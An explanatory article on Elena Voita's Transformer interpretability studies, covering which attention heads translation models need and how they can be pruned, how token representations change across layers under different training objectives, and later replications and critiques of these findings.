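# Elena Voita's studies of attention heads, layer representations and probing in Transformers

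## Who is Elena Voita, and what did the three studies set out to explain?

Elena (Lena) Voita is a researcher in natural language processing. Much of her work is about what happens inside the Transformer, the neural-network design behind modern machine translation and nearly all current language models. Three of her papers, from 2019 and 2020, each address one question on this subject.

Voita, Talbot and colleagues (2019), in *Analyzing Multi-Head Self-Attention*, asked which attention heads a translation model needs and what those heads do. An attention head is one of several parallel units in a layer that set how much each word draws from every other word. They found that a small minority of heads contributes most to the translation, largely by attending to neighbouring or grammatically related words, and that removing most of the others barely reduces translation quality.

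Voita, Sennrich and Titov (2019), in *The Bottom-up Evolution of Representations in the Transformer*, asked how a model's vector for a word changes from layer to layer. They found that the change depends on what the model learns to predict. Some models gradually lose information about the original word, others lose some of it and then recover it, and translation models keep most of it.

In *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*, Voita and Titov (2020) looked for a way to measure how well such vectors encode a property like part of speech. They proposed replacing classifier accuracy with the number of bits needed to send the property's labels to someone who already has the vectors.

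Researchers still work with these ideas. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) describes the bit-counting method and credits it to Voita and Titov. *Specialization of softmax attention heads* (2026) reports that many heads can also be removed from a simplified mathematical model of attention without serious loss.

### Career and affiliations

Voita spent four years at Yandex, the Russian technology company. According to *Elena Voita*, a profile on the site of Yandex's data school, she first worked on the core of the search engine and then became a research scientist at Yandex Research, working alongside the team behind Yandex Translate. The study of heads reflects that setting. Its models translate, its most detailed analysis concerns English to Russian, and the authors thank the Yandex Machine Translation team for discussions and inspiration.

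Voita's time at Yandex overlapped with her PhD under Ivan Titov and Rico Sennrich, who co-authored both 2019 papers. Facebook, which gave her a doctoral fellowship in 2020, listed her at the University of Amsterdam and said she worked at Yandex Research during the first two years of her PhD. Voita states on her website that the degree came from the University of Edinburgh.

On both 2019 papers, Voita is affiliated with Yandex and the University of Amsterdam, Titov with Edinburgh and Amsterdam, and Sennrich with Edinburgh and Zurich. The paper on heads, presented at the ACL conference in Florence in July 2019, has two more authors from Yandex: David Talbot and Fedor Moiseev, who is also affiliated with the Moscow Institute of Physics and Technology. The probing paper, presented at the EMNLP conference in November 2020, lists only Edinburgh and Amsterdam for its two authors, although a speaker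 profile of Voita for a 2020 event at the Swiss university EPFL still gave Yandex Research as her employer.

Voita worked at FAIR, Meta's AI research laboratory, from November 2022 until 2024. In her papers from that time, she moved from translation models to large language models, including a study of individual neurons in models with up to 66 billion parameters. Her website lists her as "Currently on sabbatical" under 2025 and has no later post. The ACL Anthology, the field's main archive of papers, has nothing under her name after 2024.

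### What a Transformer does to a word

Google researchers introduced the Transformer in *Attention Is All You Need* (2017). The network processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The translation models in Voita's study of attention heads have vocabularies of about 32,000 tokens, so a rare word is usually split into several.

Each token enters the network as a vector, here a list of 512 numbers, that combines a vector for the token itself with one for its position in the sentence. This initial vector contains no information about the surrounding words, so "bank" at a given position starts with the same vector whether the sentence is about rivers or loans.

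A stack of layers then rewrites the vectors. In each layer, attention first moves information between tokens, and a small feed-forward network then transforms each token's vector separately. The layer adds each step's output to the vector that went into that step, which is called a residual connection (*Machine Learning*, 2025). One can therefore follow a single token up through the stack. A token's vector at a given layer is its representation at that layer.

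A translation model has two such stacks. The encoder processes the source sentence and produces a representation for each token. The decoder generates the translation one token at a time, using the encoder's output and the tokens it has already generated. The models that Voita and her co-authors trained for the two 2019 papers follow the "base" configuration of the original Transformer, with six layers in each stack.

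### Training objectives and the BLEU score

A training objective is what a model learns to predict. The study of layers compares three objectives, using the same data and architecture for each.

- In machine translation (MT), the model receives the whole English sentence and predicts the target words in order, say "die", "Katze", "schläft". No encoder vector has to yield an output word directly. The encoder's top layer only has to hold whatever the decoder will need.
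- In language modelling (LM), the model predicts the next token from the ones before it. The top-layer representation of "cat" has to yield "sleeps", and nothing to the right of "cat" is available to it.
- In masked language modelling (MLM), the objective that the model BERT made popular, the model recovers hidden tokens from both sides of the context. The procedure picks 15% of tokens at random. It replaces 80% of those with a mask symbol and 10% with a random token, and leaves the remaining 10% as they are. The top-layer representation at each chosen position has to yield the original token.

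By the top layer, a token's representation must therefore predict the next word in an LM, but the token itself in an MLM. Voita and colleagues hypothesised that this difference determines which information the representation loses and gains from layer to layer.

The papers measure translation quality with BLEU, a score from 0 to 100 that Papineni and colleagues introduced in 2002. It counts how many of the words and runs of two, three and four words in a machine translation also occur in a human translation of the same text, and it penalises output that is too short. Because BLEU measures overlap rather than meaning, a correct translation in different words loses points, and scores near 100 are unrealistic. The full English–Russian models in the study of heads score 29.6 on WMT, a standard collection of translation data, and 32.4 on OpenSubtitles, a collection of film and television subtitles.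 For a sense of scale, the original Transformer with eight heads per layer scored almost 1 BLEU point more than a model of the same size with one head per layer.

### Probes and mutual information

Researchers usually use a probe to find out what the vectors inside a model contain, since a score for the output doesn't show this. A probe is a small classifier trained to predict some property from the model's representations, which stay frozen while the classifier learns. If a probe can tell nouns from verbs with high accuracy using the vectors of layer 3, researchers usually conclude that layer 3 encodes part of speech.

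By 2019 probing had produced some odd results. Zhang and Bowman had found in 2018 that untrained networks beat trained ones at identifying the word behind a vector. Blevins and colleagues had found, also in 2018, that a language model's representations got better for labelling phrases up to a certain layer and then got worse, while those of a translation encoder kept improving up to the top layer. Voita and colleagues regarded such observations as somewhat anecdotal and wanted to explain the process behind them. Voita and Titov questioned probing itself, because a probe's accuracy often differs little between a trained network and a randomly initialised one. Their main experiments use ELMo, a pretrained language model from 2018 that predates BERT and is not a Transformer, but their method works on vectors from any network.

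Both papers draw on mutual information, the number of bits that knowing one variable tells about another. For a representation X and a label Y the definition is

I(Y; X) = H(Y) − H(Y|X)

Here H(Y) is the entropy of the label, the average number of bits needed to specify it with no other knowledge, and H(Y|X) is the average number still needed once the representation is known.

Suppose a text contains only the words "cat" and "dog", in equal numbers. Guessing the word at a given position is a coin toss, so H(Y) is 1 bit. If "cat" and "dog" never share a vector, the vector identifies the word, so H(Y|X) is 0 and the mutual information is 1 bit.

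Now suppose that a higher layer moves some of the vectors closer together. Half of all occurrences fall into a cluster that the two words share equally, and the other half remain in clusters that belong to one word only. Inside the shared cluster, the two words are equally likely, so the uncertainty is 1 bit. In the other clusters it is zero. The average uncertainty is 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0 = 0.5 bits, which leaves a mutual information of 1 − 0.5 = 0.5 bits. The layer has lost half of the information the vectors held about word identity. With 1,000 equally common words instead of two, the maximum mutual information would be log₂ 1,000, or about 10 bits.

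Mutual information measures how much a representation reveals about a label, but not how complicated a rule is needed to extract that label. Two sets of vectors can have the same mutual information with part of speech even if a simple classifier is enough for one and the other requires a large network and a great deal of data. This limitation matters for the probing paper, in which Voita and Titov proposed codelength, a bit count that also accounts for the complexity of the rule.

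### Attention and its heads

Attention starts from three vectors for each token, which the model computes from the token's current representation: a query, a key and a value. Course slides from the University of Edinburgh explain the roles in terms of looking. The queries belong to the positions one looks from, the keys to the positions one looks at, and the values to the positions one takes content from. Stacked into matrices Q, K and V with one row per token, they go into the formula

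Attention(Q, K, V) = softmax(QKᵀ/√dₖ)V

QKᵀ contains the dot product of every query with every key, which is large when the two vectors point the same way. Dividing by √dₖ, where dₖ is the number of dimensions in a key vector, keeps the dot products from growing with dₖ. Softmax turns each row into positive weights that add up to 1, and multiplying by V gives each token the weighted average of the value vectors.

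One row is enough to see it work. Take "the cat sleeps" again, with keys of length 4, and compute the row for "sleeps". Say its query has dot products of 0, 4 and 2 with the keys of "the", "cat" and "sleeps". Division by √4 = 2 gives 0, 2 and 1. Softmax raises the constant e (about 2.718) to each of these powers, which gives 1, 7.39 and 2.72, and divides by their sum, 11.11. The weights come to 0.09, 0.67 and 0.24. If the value vectors are (1, 0), (0, 1) and (1, 1), the output for "sleeps" is

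0.09 × (1, 0) + 0.67 × (0, 1) + 0.24 × (1, 1) = (0.33, 0.91)

Two thirds of what "sleeps" receives comes from its subject. Without the division by 2, "cat" would have taken 0.87 of the weight.

A Transformer layer runs several such computations in parallel, and each of them is a head. Head i has its own three learned matrices, Aᵢ, Bᵢ and Cᵢ, so it can match tokens by its own criteria:

headᵢ = Attention(QAᵢ, KBᵢ, VCᵢ)

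The layer lays the outputs end to end and multiplies the result by one more learned matrix, W:

MultiHead(Q, K, V) = Concat(head₁, …, head₈)W

With eight heads and vectors of 512 numbers, each head produces its own block of 64 numbers. A researcher can therefore remove a head from a trained model by setting its block to zero, which leaves the outputs of the other seven unchanged.

The encoder has 6 layers, each with 8 self-attention heads, which let the tokens of the source sentence draw on one another. Each of the 6 decoder layers has 8 heads for self-attention among the words written so far and 8 for decoder-encoder attention, where the queries come from the decoder and the keys and values from the encoder's output. The model therefore has 48 heads of each type, or 144 in total. The study of heads deals mainly with the 48 in the encoder.

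Before 2019, researchers had rarely examined these heads individually. Raganato and Tiedemann (2018) derived a syntactic tree for each sentence from the encoder's attention weights, but did not check which heads follow which grammatical relations. Voita and colleagues write that other studies, including a 2018 paper of Voita's own, averaged the attention weights over all heads or looked only at the maximum.

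Averaging the heads' weights or taking their maximum hides differences between the heads. If one head gives "sleeps" the weights 0.09, 0.67 and 0.24 from the example, and a second gives it 0.67, 0.09 and 0.24, the average is 0.38, 0.38 and 0.24. That suggests the model favors neither "the" nor "cat", although each head puts most of its weight on one of them. The maximum is 0.67, 0.67 and 0.24, which shows that some head attends to each word but not which head. Both figures also treat the two heads as equally important, when the translation might depend only on the first.

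## Which attention heads does a translation model need, and what do they do?

Voita and colleagues first measured how much each encoder head contributes to a trained model's output, and looked for patterns in what the most important heads attend to. They then removed heads and measured how much translation quality fell. They trained models to translate from English into Russian, German and French, using 2.5 million WMT sentence pairs for each language. They also trained another English–Russian model on 6 million pairs of subtitles.

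### Confidence and relevance

The simpler of their two measures is confidence. For each token, they take the largest attention weight the head gives to any token, leaving out the end-of-sentence symbol, and average these maxima over a set of sentences. In the earlier example, "sleeps" had weights of 0.09, 0.67 and 0.24, so its maximum is 0.67. A head with a confidence near 1 almost always puts nearly all its attention on a single token. But confidence does not measure how the rest of the network uses the head's output.

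Relevance takes the rest of the network into account. It is computed with layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), a method first developed to find the pixels behind an image classifier's decision. LRP starts from the score of the word the model ranks highest and passes that score backwards through the network. Where a neuron's value is a sum, each input receives a share of the neuron's relevance in proportion to what it added. For example, if two inputs contribute 3 and 1 to a sum with a relevance of 0.8, the first receives 0.6 and the second 0.2, so the total stays the same. An input that feeds several neurons receives a share from each of them.

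A head's relevance for one prediction is the summed relevance of its output neurons, divided by the total for all heads in the layer. Its final score is the average over every word the model generates for a development set. Because of the division, these scores can rank heads within a layer but can't be used to compare heads in different layers.

LRP is an approximation. This version ignores non-linear activation functions, although the feed-forward networks contain one that sets negative values to zero. An input's share of the relevance can also be negative or exceed 100%. For example, contributions of 3 and −1 sum to 2, so the inputs get 150% and −50% of the relevance.

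In every layer, a few heads were far more relevant than the others, and most of these had high confidence. The one clear exception was the most relevant head in the first layer, which had low confidence.

### Three roles

Voita and colleagues looked at the attention weights of the most relevant heads and defined three roles.

- A positional head puts its largest weight on the same relative position at least 90% of the time. In practice this was always the token just before or just after. Every positional head had a confidence above 0.8.
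- A syntactic head connects words that stand in a particular grammatical relation, such as a verb and its object. Its accuracy has to be at least 10% higher than that of a fixed-position baseline.
- A rare-word head puts its largest weight on the least frequent tokens in the sentence.

Accuracy is how often a word's largest attention weight falls on the word that an automatic parser links it to. The baseline always picks the most common relative position for the relation, which shows how much accuracy is possible from position alone. For example, English adjectives usually come right before their nouns, so a head that always attends to the next token would find most of the nouns. The table gives the best head's accuracy for English–Russian, followed by the baseline's, in per cent.

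| From → to | WMT | OpenSubtitles |
|---|---|---|
| verb → subject | 45 / 35 | 77 / 45 |
| subject → verb | 52 / 35 | 70 / 45 |
| verb → object | 78 / 41 | 61 / 46 |
| object → verb | 73 / 41 | 84 / 46 |
| noun → adjective | 74 / 72 | 81 / 80 |
| adjective → noun | 82 / 72 | 81 / 80 |
| verb → adverb | 48 / 46 | 38 / 33 |
| adverb → verb | 52 / 46 | 42 / 33 |

The evidence is strong for objects and good for subjects, but weak for adjectives and adverbs, where the best head often does little better than a fixed position. The paper doesn't specify whether "10% higher" means percentage points or a relative gain, which affects borderline cases. On WMT, for example, adverb to verb passes only if the 10% is relative.

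Heads track subjects much better in the subtitles model than in the WMT model. Voita and colleagues suggest, without testing it, that this is because film dialogue contains more "I" and "you". First- and second-person subjects make up 53% of cases in the subtitles and 9% in WMT, and a Russian verb has to agree with its subject.

The low-confidence head in the first layer was the rare-word head, which all four models had. In the subtitles model, Voita and colleagues counted only sentences whose rarest token was outside the 500 most frequent. The head attended most to the rarest token in 66% of these sentences and to one of the two rarest in 83%. In the WMT models, it attended most to one of the two rarest in more than half of such cases. High relevance need not mean that the role is useful for translation, and later evidence suggests that this head reflects overfitting.

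### Pruning with gates

Many heads had no recognisable role. They might have been redundant, or they might have done something vital that was harder to name. To find out, Voita and colleagues gave each head a gate, a single number g that multiplies the head's output:

MultiHead(Q, K, V) = Concat(g₁ · head₁, …, g₈ · head₈)W

Each head has its own gate, which doesn't depend on the input sentence. A gate of 1 leaves the head unchanged, and a gate of 0 removes it.

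Ideally, training would minimise the translation error plus a penalty on the number of nonzero gates (the L0 norm). But training works by following the slope of the loss, and this count has no useful slope. It stays the same when a gate moves from 0.6 to 0.5 and drops only when the gate reaches zero. Trying every combination isn't feasible either, since 48 heads have 2⁴⁸ subsets, or about 280 trillion.

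The way around this comes from Louizos, Welling and Kingma (2017), in *Learning Sparse Neural Networks through L0 Regularization*. They replaced each fixed gate with a random one and penalised the probability that it is open. Their gates follow what they call the Hard Concrete distribution, and drawing one takes four steps:

1. Draw a number u evenly between 0 and 1.
2. Compute s = sigmoid((log u − log(1 − u) + log α)/β), where the sigmoid function squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. Training adjusts log α, which each head has to itself. The temperature β is fixed.
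3. Stretch the result to a slightly wider range, from γ to ζ, by computing s(ζ − γ) + γ.
4. Set anything below 0 to exactly 0 and anything above 1 to exactly 1.

The stretching is what allows a gate to close completely, because without it s would come close to 0 but never reach it. The probability that a gate isn't zero has a simple formula:

P(g ≠ 0) = sigmoid(log α − β log(−γ/ζ))

Louizos and colleagues used γ = −0.1, ζ = 1.1 and β = 2/3. Then log(0.1/1.1) is −2.40, and two thirds of that is −1.60, so the probability that a gate is at least partly open is sigmoid(log α + 1.60). This is about 0.83 when log α = 0 and falls to about 0.20 if training lowers log α to −3. The probability changes smoothly with log α, so training can use its gradient.

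The full loss is

L = L_xent + λL_C

L_xent is the usual translation loss (cross-entropy), and L_C is the expected number of open gates, found by adding up each head's probability of having an open gate. For example, two heads with log α at 0 and −3 would contribute 0.83 + 0.20 = 1.03 to L_C. The coefficient λ sets how strongly the training objective penalizes open gates, so different values of λ yield models with different numbers of heads.

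Voita and colleagues started from a fully trained model, added the gates and continued training with this loss. When they pruned only encoder heads, they froze the decoder so that it couldn't take over the removed heads' functions. Nearly all gates ended up almost certainly open or almost certainly closed, so the final model could run as an ordinary Transformer with fewer heads.

### How many heads were enough

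On WMT, 10 of the 48 encoder heads were enough to stay within 0.15 BLEU of the full model. On OpenSubtitles, the model lost only 0.25 BLEU with 4 encoder heads left. That encoder has six layers, so at least two of them had no heads left and moved no information between tokens.

Voita and colleagues then pruned all three types of head together, this time without freezing the decoder. They also trained models with the same small sets of heads from scratch, starting from random weights. These are the WMT results:

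| Heads left (encoder / decoder / decoder-encoder) | Total | BLEU, pruned | BLEU, from scratch |
|---|---|---|---|
| 48 / 48 / 48 | 144 | – | 29.6 |
| 14 / 31 / 30 | 75 | 29.62 | 29.47 |
| 12 / 21 / 25 | 58 | 29.36 | 28.95 |
| 8 / 13 / 15 | 36 | 29.06 | 28.56 |
| 5 / 9 / 12 | 26 | 28.90 | 28.41 |

With 58 heads, the pruned model lost about a quarter of a BLEU point, while the model trained from scratch lost about two thirds of a point. So a trained model doesn't need most of its heads, but having them during training seems to help.

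Pruning removed encoder heads first and decoder-encoder heads last. The late removal of decoder-encoder heads is expected, because the decoder has no other access to the source sentence. Within the decoder, the remaining self-attention heads were mainly in the lower layers and the remaining decoder-encoder heads mainly in the higher ones. Voita and colleagues take this to mean that the lower layers mostly model the target language, while the upper layers use information from the source sentence.

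The evidence linking the importance of heads to their roles comes from the encoder of the subtitles model. When pruning left 17 of its 48 heads, every role was still present. With fewer heads, some positional heads also started to track grammatical relations. This supports the claim that the roles matter, but it is weaker evidence about any individual head, since a surviving head may have taken on its role during pruning.

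### Do the results hold up?

In *Are Sixteen Heads Really Better than One?*, Michel, Levy and Neubig (2019) independently found similar redundancy. They removed one head at a time from an English–French model with 16 heads per layer, without further training. Translation quality changed by a statistically significant amount for only 8 of the 96 encoder heads, and for 4 of those 8 it improved. In most layers, a single head was enough. The largest exception was the last layer of decoder-encoder attention, where keeping only one head lowered the BLEU score by 13.56 points.

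Removing heads from all layers at once was much harder. Michel and colleagues ranked the heads by how sensitive the loss was to each one, and could remove about 20% of the translation model's heads and 40% of BERT's before performance fell noticeably. Voita's models lost well over half their heads with little drop in quality, but their remaining weights could adapt to the removal.

Pruning worked less well when Behnke and Heafield (2020) tried to repeat it in *Losing Heads in the Lottery*. They ran Voita and colleagues' code on English–German, a pair the original study had analysed, though it had pruned only English–Russian models. The English–German model lost 0.3 BLEU with 22% of the heads removed, 2.0 with 53% removed and 4.3 with 67% removed, whereas Voita's English–Russian model had lost about 0.24 with 60% removed. Longer training and different learning rates didn't help.

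Behnke and Heafield pruned most heads in another way, using Voita's confidence measure. They trained a model briefly, removed the least confident heads, reset the remaining weights to an early checkpoint and repeated the cycle. A Turkish–English model lost only 0.1 BLEU on average after they removed 72% of its heads, and 0.7 after 83%. A small English–German model lost 0.2 BLEU after they removed three quarters of its encoder heads. So the redundancy isn't limited to English–Russian, and the confidence measure, though crude, was good enough for choosing which heads to remove.

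Li, Cotterell and Sachan (2021), in *Differentiable Subset Pruning of Transformer Heads*, compared several pruning methods, including their own, on the same German–English model, which has 72 heads and scores about 34.5 BLEU unpruned. Their method learns a gate for each head but lets the user set the number of heads in advance. They ran it both with the model's weights frozen and with the weights training alongside the gates.

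| Heads left | Michel's score, weights frozen | Li's gates, weights frozen | Voita's gates, weights training | Li's gates, weights training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | 11.18 | 32.21 | 34.14 | 34.83 |
| 36 | 1.20 | 25.84 | 33.82 | 34.58 |
| 24 | 0.13 | 20.40 | 33.44 | 33.72 |
| 4 | 0.04 | 0.16 | 29.09 | 30.33 |

Voita's method comes close to the best results until very few heads remain. The largest difference is between frozen and trainable weights. With 24 heads left, Li's own gates score 20.40 if the rest of the model is frozen and 33.72 if it can be trained. The claim in Voita's title that "the rest can be pruned" is therefore true of a model that can adjust to losing those heads. They may still contribute to the translation before pruning starts.

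These figures don't fully explain the failure on English–German. Li and colleagues applied Voita's penalty throughout training, whereas Behnke and Heafield followed the original method and pruned a trained model. That might account for the difference, although Voita and colleagues found in preliminary tests that starting from a trained model worked only slightly better. Li and colleagues also found λ hard to control. On BERT, raising it from 0.0009 to 0.0014 cut the number of heads from 30 to 11.

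Whether weights can adapt also affects which heads look important. *Transformers are uninterpretable with myopic methods* (2023) points out that studies that hold the other heads fixed mostly find no strong connection between a head's importance and whether it has a readable role, while Voita's approach does find one. It also cautions that if the heads change too much during fine-tuning, they no longer correspond one to one with the original heads, and conclusions about the pruned model may not apply to the full one.

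### Why attention weights don't settle a head's role

Voita's three roles describe where a head puts its attention weight, not what it contributes. The head's output is a weighted sum of value vectors, and those vectors differ in length. Suppose a head gives weight 0.9 to a token whose value vector has length 0.1, and weight 0.1 to a token whose value vector has length 5. The contributions have lengths 0.09 and 0.5, so most of the output comes from the token with less weight. Later layers may also not use the output, or another head may supply the same information.

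*Measuring Affinity between Attention-Head Weight Subspaces via the Projection Kernel* (2026) gives further reasons for caution, noting that heads often put excessive weight on the first token and that people can deliberately manipulate explanations based on attention.

Voita later changed her definition for this reason. Ferrando and Voita (2024), in *Information Flow Routes*, traced predictions back through Llama 2, a 7-billion-parameter language model, and kept only the connections that contributed enough at each step. They scored each contribution by how close it is to the sum it belongs to. For contributions of 3 and 1, the shares are again 75% and 25%. For 3 and −1, they are 100% and 0%, which avoids the odd figures LRP produces.

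On this measure, a head counts as a previous-token head if more than half of its influence comes from the previous token in at least 70% of cases. Llama 2 has several such heads, and almost all of them are by far the most important heads in their layers. This extends the finding about positional heads from translation encoders to a much larger language model. Ferrando and Voita also found heads that join the pieces of a split word.

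Their results also show that a head's importance depends on the kind of text, so a head that seems dispensable on average may be essential for some text. The most important heads for addition were among the least important on ordinary web text, and different heads again mattered for code or for languages other than English.

### Gating heads in large language models

*Causal Head Gating* (Nam, Conklin and colleagues, 2025) still uses the idea of one learned gate per head, applying it to four Llama 3 models with 1 to 8 billion parameters and frozen weights. The gates are fitted twice for each task, once with mild pressure to open and once with mild pressure to close. A head is "facilitating" if its gate stays open under pressure to close, which means that the task depends on it. A head is "interfering" if its gate stays shut under pressure to open. If the gate follows the pressure, the head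 is irrelevant to the task.

On questions about syntax, 63% of heads were irrelevant and about 26% were facilitating. On mathematics, about 53% were facilitating. Nam and colleagues checked the labels by switching heads off, and performance fell, rose or stayed level in line with the labels.

They also repeated the fitting with ten random seeds, and the selected heads changed from run to run. On the syntax task, between 68% and 73% of heads were facilitating in at least one run, depending on the model, but no more than 1.5% were facilitating in all ten. The models seem to contain many different sets of heads that can each perform the task, and whether a given head matters seems to depend on which others are active. If translation models are similar, the 10 encoder heads that remained after pruning on WMT may not be the only sufficient set.

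Gates identify heads that matter, but Nam and colleagues stress that they don't reveal what those heads compute. One way to investigate this is to examine a head's attention weights together with its effect on the output. *Multi-Granular Node Pruning for Causal Circuit Discovery* (2025) does this for the heads that survive its own pruning. Each of its prompts names two people, say Mary and John, then has John give something to the other person and stops just before the recipient's name, so the next word should be "Mary". Most of the surviving heads in the late layers put a high weight on "Mary" and raise its score. A few put a high weight on "John" and lower its score. Both groups attend strongly to a name, so attention weights alone don't show whether a head promotes or suppresses the name it attends to.

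## How does a word's representation change from layer to layer?

Voita and colleagues hypothesized that the training objective determines what a token's representation loses and gains as it passes through the network. To test this, they compared a translation model, a language model and a masked language model layer by layer in three ways.

### The information bottleneck

The hypothesis builds on the information bottleneck, an idea that Tishby, Pereira and Bialek introduced in 1999. They asked how to compress an input X into a representation X̃ that is still useful for predicting an output Y. The best representation maximises

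I(X̃; Y) − βI(X̃; X)

The first term rewards information about the output. The second penalises information about the input, and β sets the price per bit.

Suppose the input is "cat", "cats", "dog" or "dogs", all equally likely, and the task is to predict whether the word is singular or plural. With β = 0.5, a representation that keeps the whole word has 1 bit about the output and 2 bits about the input, and scores 1 − 0.5 × 2 = 0. One that keeps only whether the word is singular or plural has 1 bit about each, and scores 1 − 0.5 × 1 = 0.5. The compressed representation scores higher because the task doesn't require distinguishing cats from dogs.

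Tishby and Zaslavsky argued in 2015 that a deep network approaches this optimum layer by layer. If so, what the network discards depends on what it has to predict. But other tokens also draw on a single token's vector through attention, so that vector may keep information that its own prediction doesn't need.

### Three models trained on the same data

Voita and colleagues gave the three models the same architecture, data and initial weights. The LM and the MLM use only the encoder stack and read only the English side of the data. They repeated the experiments with English–German and English–French data, training sets of 2.5 to 38 million sentence pairs, and several random initialisations. They report the same findings throughout.

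Two differences between the models remain. The MLM trained for a million steps, while the others trained until they converged. The LM also has no access to the words to the right of a token, so comparing it with the other models varies both the available context and the prediction target.

### What a token's vector keeps

Mutual information is hard to compute for vectors of 512 continuous numbers, so Voita and colleagues turned the vectors into categories, for which it is easy to compute. They collected 5 million occurrences of the 1,000 most frequent tokens and, at each layer, grouped nearby vectors into 10,000 clusters. They then replaced each vector with its cluster's label, as in the earlier example with "cat" and "dog".

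In the language model, information about the input token fell from layer to layer. It also fell in the translation encoder, but much less sharply, presumably because the decoder needs to know the exact word. In the masked language model, it fell at first and then recovered in the top two layers. Voita and colleagues call the first stage context encoding and the second token reconstruction.

The masked language model received unaltered text in this test, so the input token was also the correct output. To distinguish information about the input from information about the output, the researchers looked at positions where a random token had replaced the original, as if "the cat sleeps" had become "the lamp sleeps". In higher layers, the vector held less information about "lamp" and more about "cat". Similarly, the left-to-right language model's vectors lost information about the current token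 and gained information about the next one. The translation encoder's vectors only lost information about the current token, since none of them has to produce an output word directly.

The recovery in the MLM is possible because a single token's vector can gain information from other tokens, even though a whole layer can't contain more information about the sentence than the layer below passes on to it. In "the cat sleeps", the vector for "sleeps" may pick up information about "cat" in a low layer. If the vector for "cat" then loses some information about its own identity, attention in a higher layer can restore that information from the vector for "sleeps". The surrounding words also narrow down which word fits.

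These stages may explain Zhang and Bowman's odd finding that words are easier to identify from an untrained network's vectors than from a trained network's. No training objective has led the untrained network to discard information about the word.

### Which vectors lie close together

As a second test, Voita and colleagues checked whether nearby vectors share a property. They picked 100 words at random from the 5,000 most frequent, collected 1,000 occurrences of each and looked at each occurrence's nearest neighbours.

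For word identity, they added 9,000 occurrences of words easily confused with the first, such as "are", "was" and "were" for "is". Neighbours picked at random would be the right word about 10% of the time. The curves closely resembled those for mutual information, including the MLM's loss and recovery of word identity.

Information about a word's position in the sentence decreased through the layers of the LM and the MLM but remained noticeable in the translation encoder, even in the top layer. In the LM, the identity of the previous word became less important and that of the next word more important. In the MLM, the importance of both neighbouring words increased until the second layer and then declined.

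The last property was the CCG supertag, a grammatical label that records what a word combines with on either side. The tag of "sleeps" is S\NP, meaning the word forms a sentence (S) with a noun phrase (NP) on its left. The tag of "sees" is (S\NP)/NP, because the verb also needs a noun phrase on its right. The LM first accumulated information about the left-hand part of the tag, then lost it while gaining information about the right-hand part. In the MLM, the tag became less important in the higher layers, where the model reconstructs the token.

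### How much tokens change and influence one another

The third method, projection-weighted canonical correlation analysis (PWCCA), measures how similar two sets of vectors are. Morcos, Raghu and Bengio proposed it in *Insights on representational similarity in neural networks with canonical correlation* (2018). Canonical correlation analysis looks for a weighted sum of the numbers in one set of vectors that correlates as strongly as possible with a weighted sum of the numbers in the other. It then looks for further such pairs, each independent of the earlier ones. PWCCA averages the correlations ρᵢ, giving a larger weight αᵢ to those that account for more of the original vectors:

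similarity = Σαᵢρᵢ / Σαᵢ

If the correlations are 0.9 and 0.3 and their weights are 3 and 1, the similarity is (2.7 + 0.3)/4 = 0.75. A value of 1 means that each set is a linear transformation of the other, and 0 means no correlation.

Voita and colleagues applied PWCCA to the tokens of 5,000 sentences. Models with different objectives differed far more than models with the same objective but different initial weights, so the objective shapes the representations. The translation encoder and the MLM resembled each other more than either resembled the LM. In the translation encoder, the change from one layer to the next shrank steadily towards the top. The change did not shrink steadily in the LM or the MLM, which fits the idea that these two models go through distinct stages.

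To measure a token's influence, the researchers stopped other tokens from attending to it at one layer and measured how much those tokens' vectors changed. In the translation encoder and the LM, frequent tokens changed more from layer to layer than rare ones, while rare tokens generally had more influence on others. In the MLM, rare tokens changed more during reconstruction.

### The rare-word head as overfitting

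Rare tokens had an extreme influence in the first layer of the translation encoder and in every layer of the LM, but not in the lower layers of the MLM. Voita and colleagues suspected that the MLM's training caused this difference. That training hides or replaces some input tokens, so the model can't rely too heavily on any one token before it has processed the context.

Voita and colleagues tested this by training new translation models and LMs in which each input token had a 10% chance of being replaced with a random one. The extreme influence of rare tokens disappeared. They concluded that the rare-word head, which the study of heads had found in the first layer of every translation model, is probably a result of overfitting. The models may use rare words to memorise translations, since a rare word almost identifies the training sentence it comes from.

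The evidence for this is indirect. The experiment measured the influence of rare tokens, not whether the head disappeared, and the paper gives no translation scores for the new models. Random replacement may also make rare words in particular less reliable. If the replacements are drawn evenly from a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, about 98% fall outside the 500 most frequent. A rare word in the input is then often noise, and a model would learn to give it less weight even if rare words were useful for translation.

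### Does the information really disappear?

Voita and colleagues cautioned that mutual information is hard to estimate from a finite sample of vectors with many dimensions, and used the other two methods partly for that reason. Saxe, Bansal and colleagues raised a more basic objection in *On the information bottleneck theory of deep learning* (2019, first presented in 2018). They examined a claim by Shwartz-Ziv and Tishby that networks first gain information about their input during training and then lose some of it, and that this loss explains why they work well on new data.

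Saxe and colleagues reproduced the loss in a small network with the tanh activation function, which flattens out at −1 and 1. The loss disappeared when they switched to ReLU, which sets negative values to zero and leaves positive ones alone. The difference arose because Shwartz-Ziv and Tishby had measured the loss by sorting each neuron's values into 30 bins, and tanh squeezes many different large values into the outermost bins. The measurement therefore treated those values as the same, although the network itself does not use bins. Saxe and colleagues also found that some networks worked well on new data without compression, and that others compressed but overfitted.

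Much of this dispute does not apply to Voita's study, because it compares the layers of a trained network, not stages of training, and makes no claim about performance on new data. But its clusters raise the same problem as the bins. If the vectors for "cat" and "dog" move close together without coinciding, clustering may put them in the same group even though each exact vector still identifies its word.

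Later work suggests that even a top-layer vector still determines the current token and all the tokens before it. In *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible*, Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues (2025) proved that in decoder-only language models, which like Voita's LM attend only to earlier tokens, two different texts almost never produce the same vector at their last token. They found no exception in billions of comparisons across six models. The proof assumes smooth activation functions, so it doesn't strictly cover Voita's LM, which uses ReLU.

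Nikolaou and colleagues also recovered exact texts from a layer's vectors by trying candidate tokens one position at a time. According to *Recovering Input Text from Hidden States* (2026), only one text fits the vectors, and the difficulty is finding it efficiently.

When Voita and colleagues write that a representation loses a token's identity, the safest reading is that the identity becomes harder to extract from the distances between vectors. The nearest-neighbour test also relies on distances, so it supports this reading but no stronger one. It is still reasonable to think that a network loses some kinds of information and keeps others. Saxe and colleagues trained a linear network on 30 relevant and 70 irrelevant inputs, and measured information as if the vectors contained some noise. Information about the irrelevant inputs eventually fell, although information about the input as a whole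 did not.

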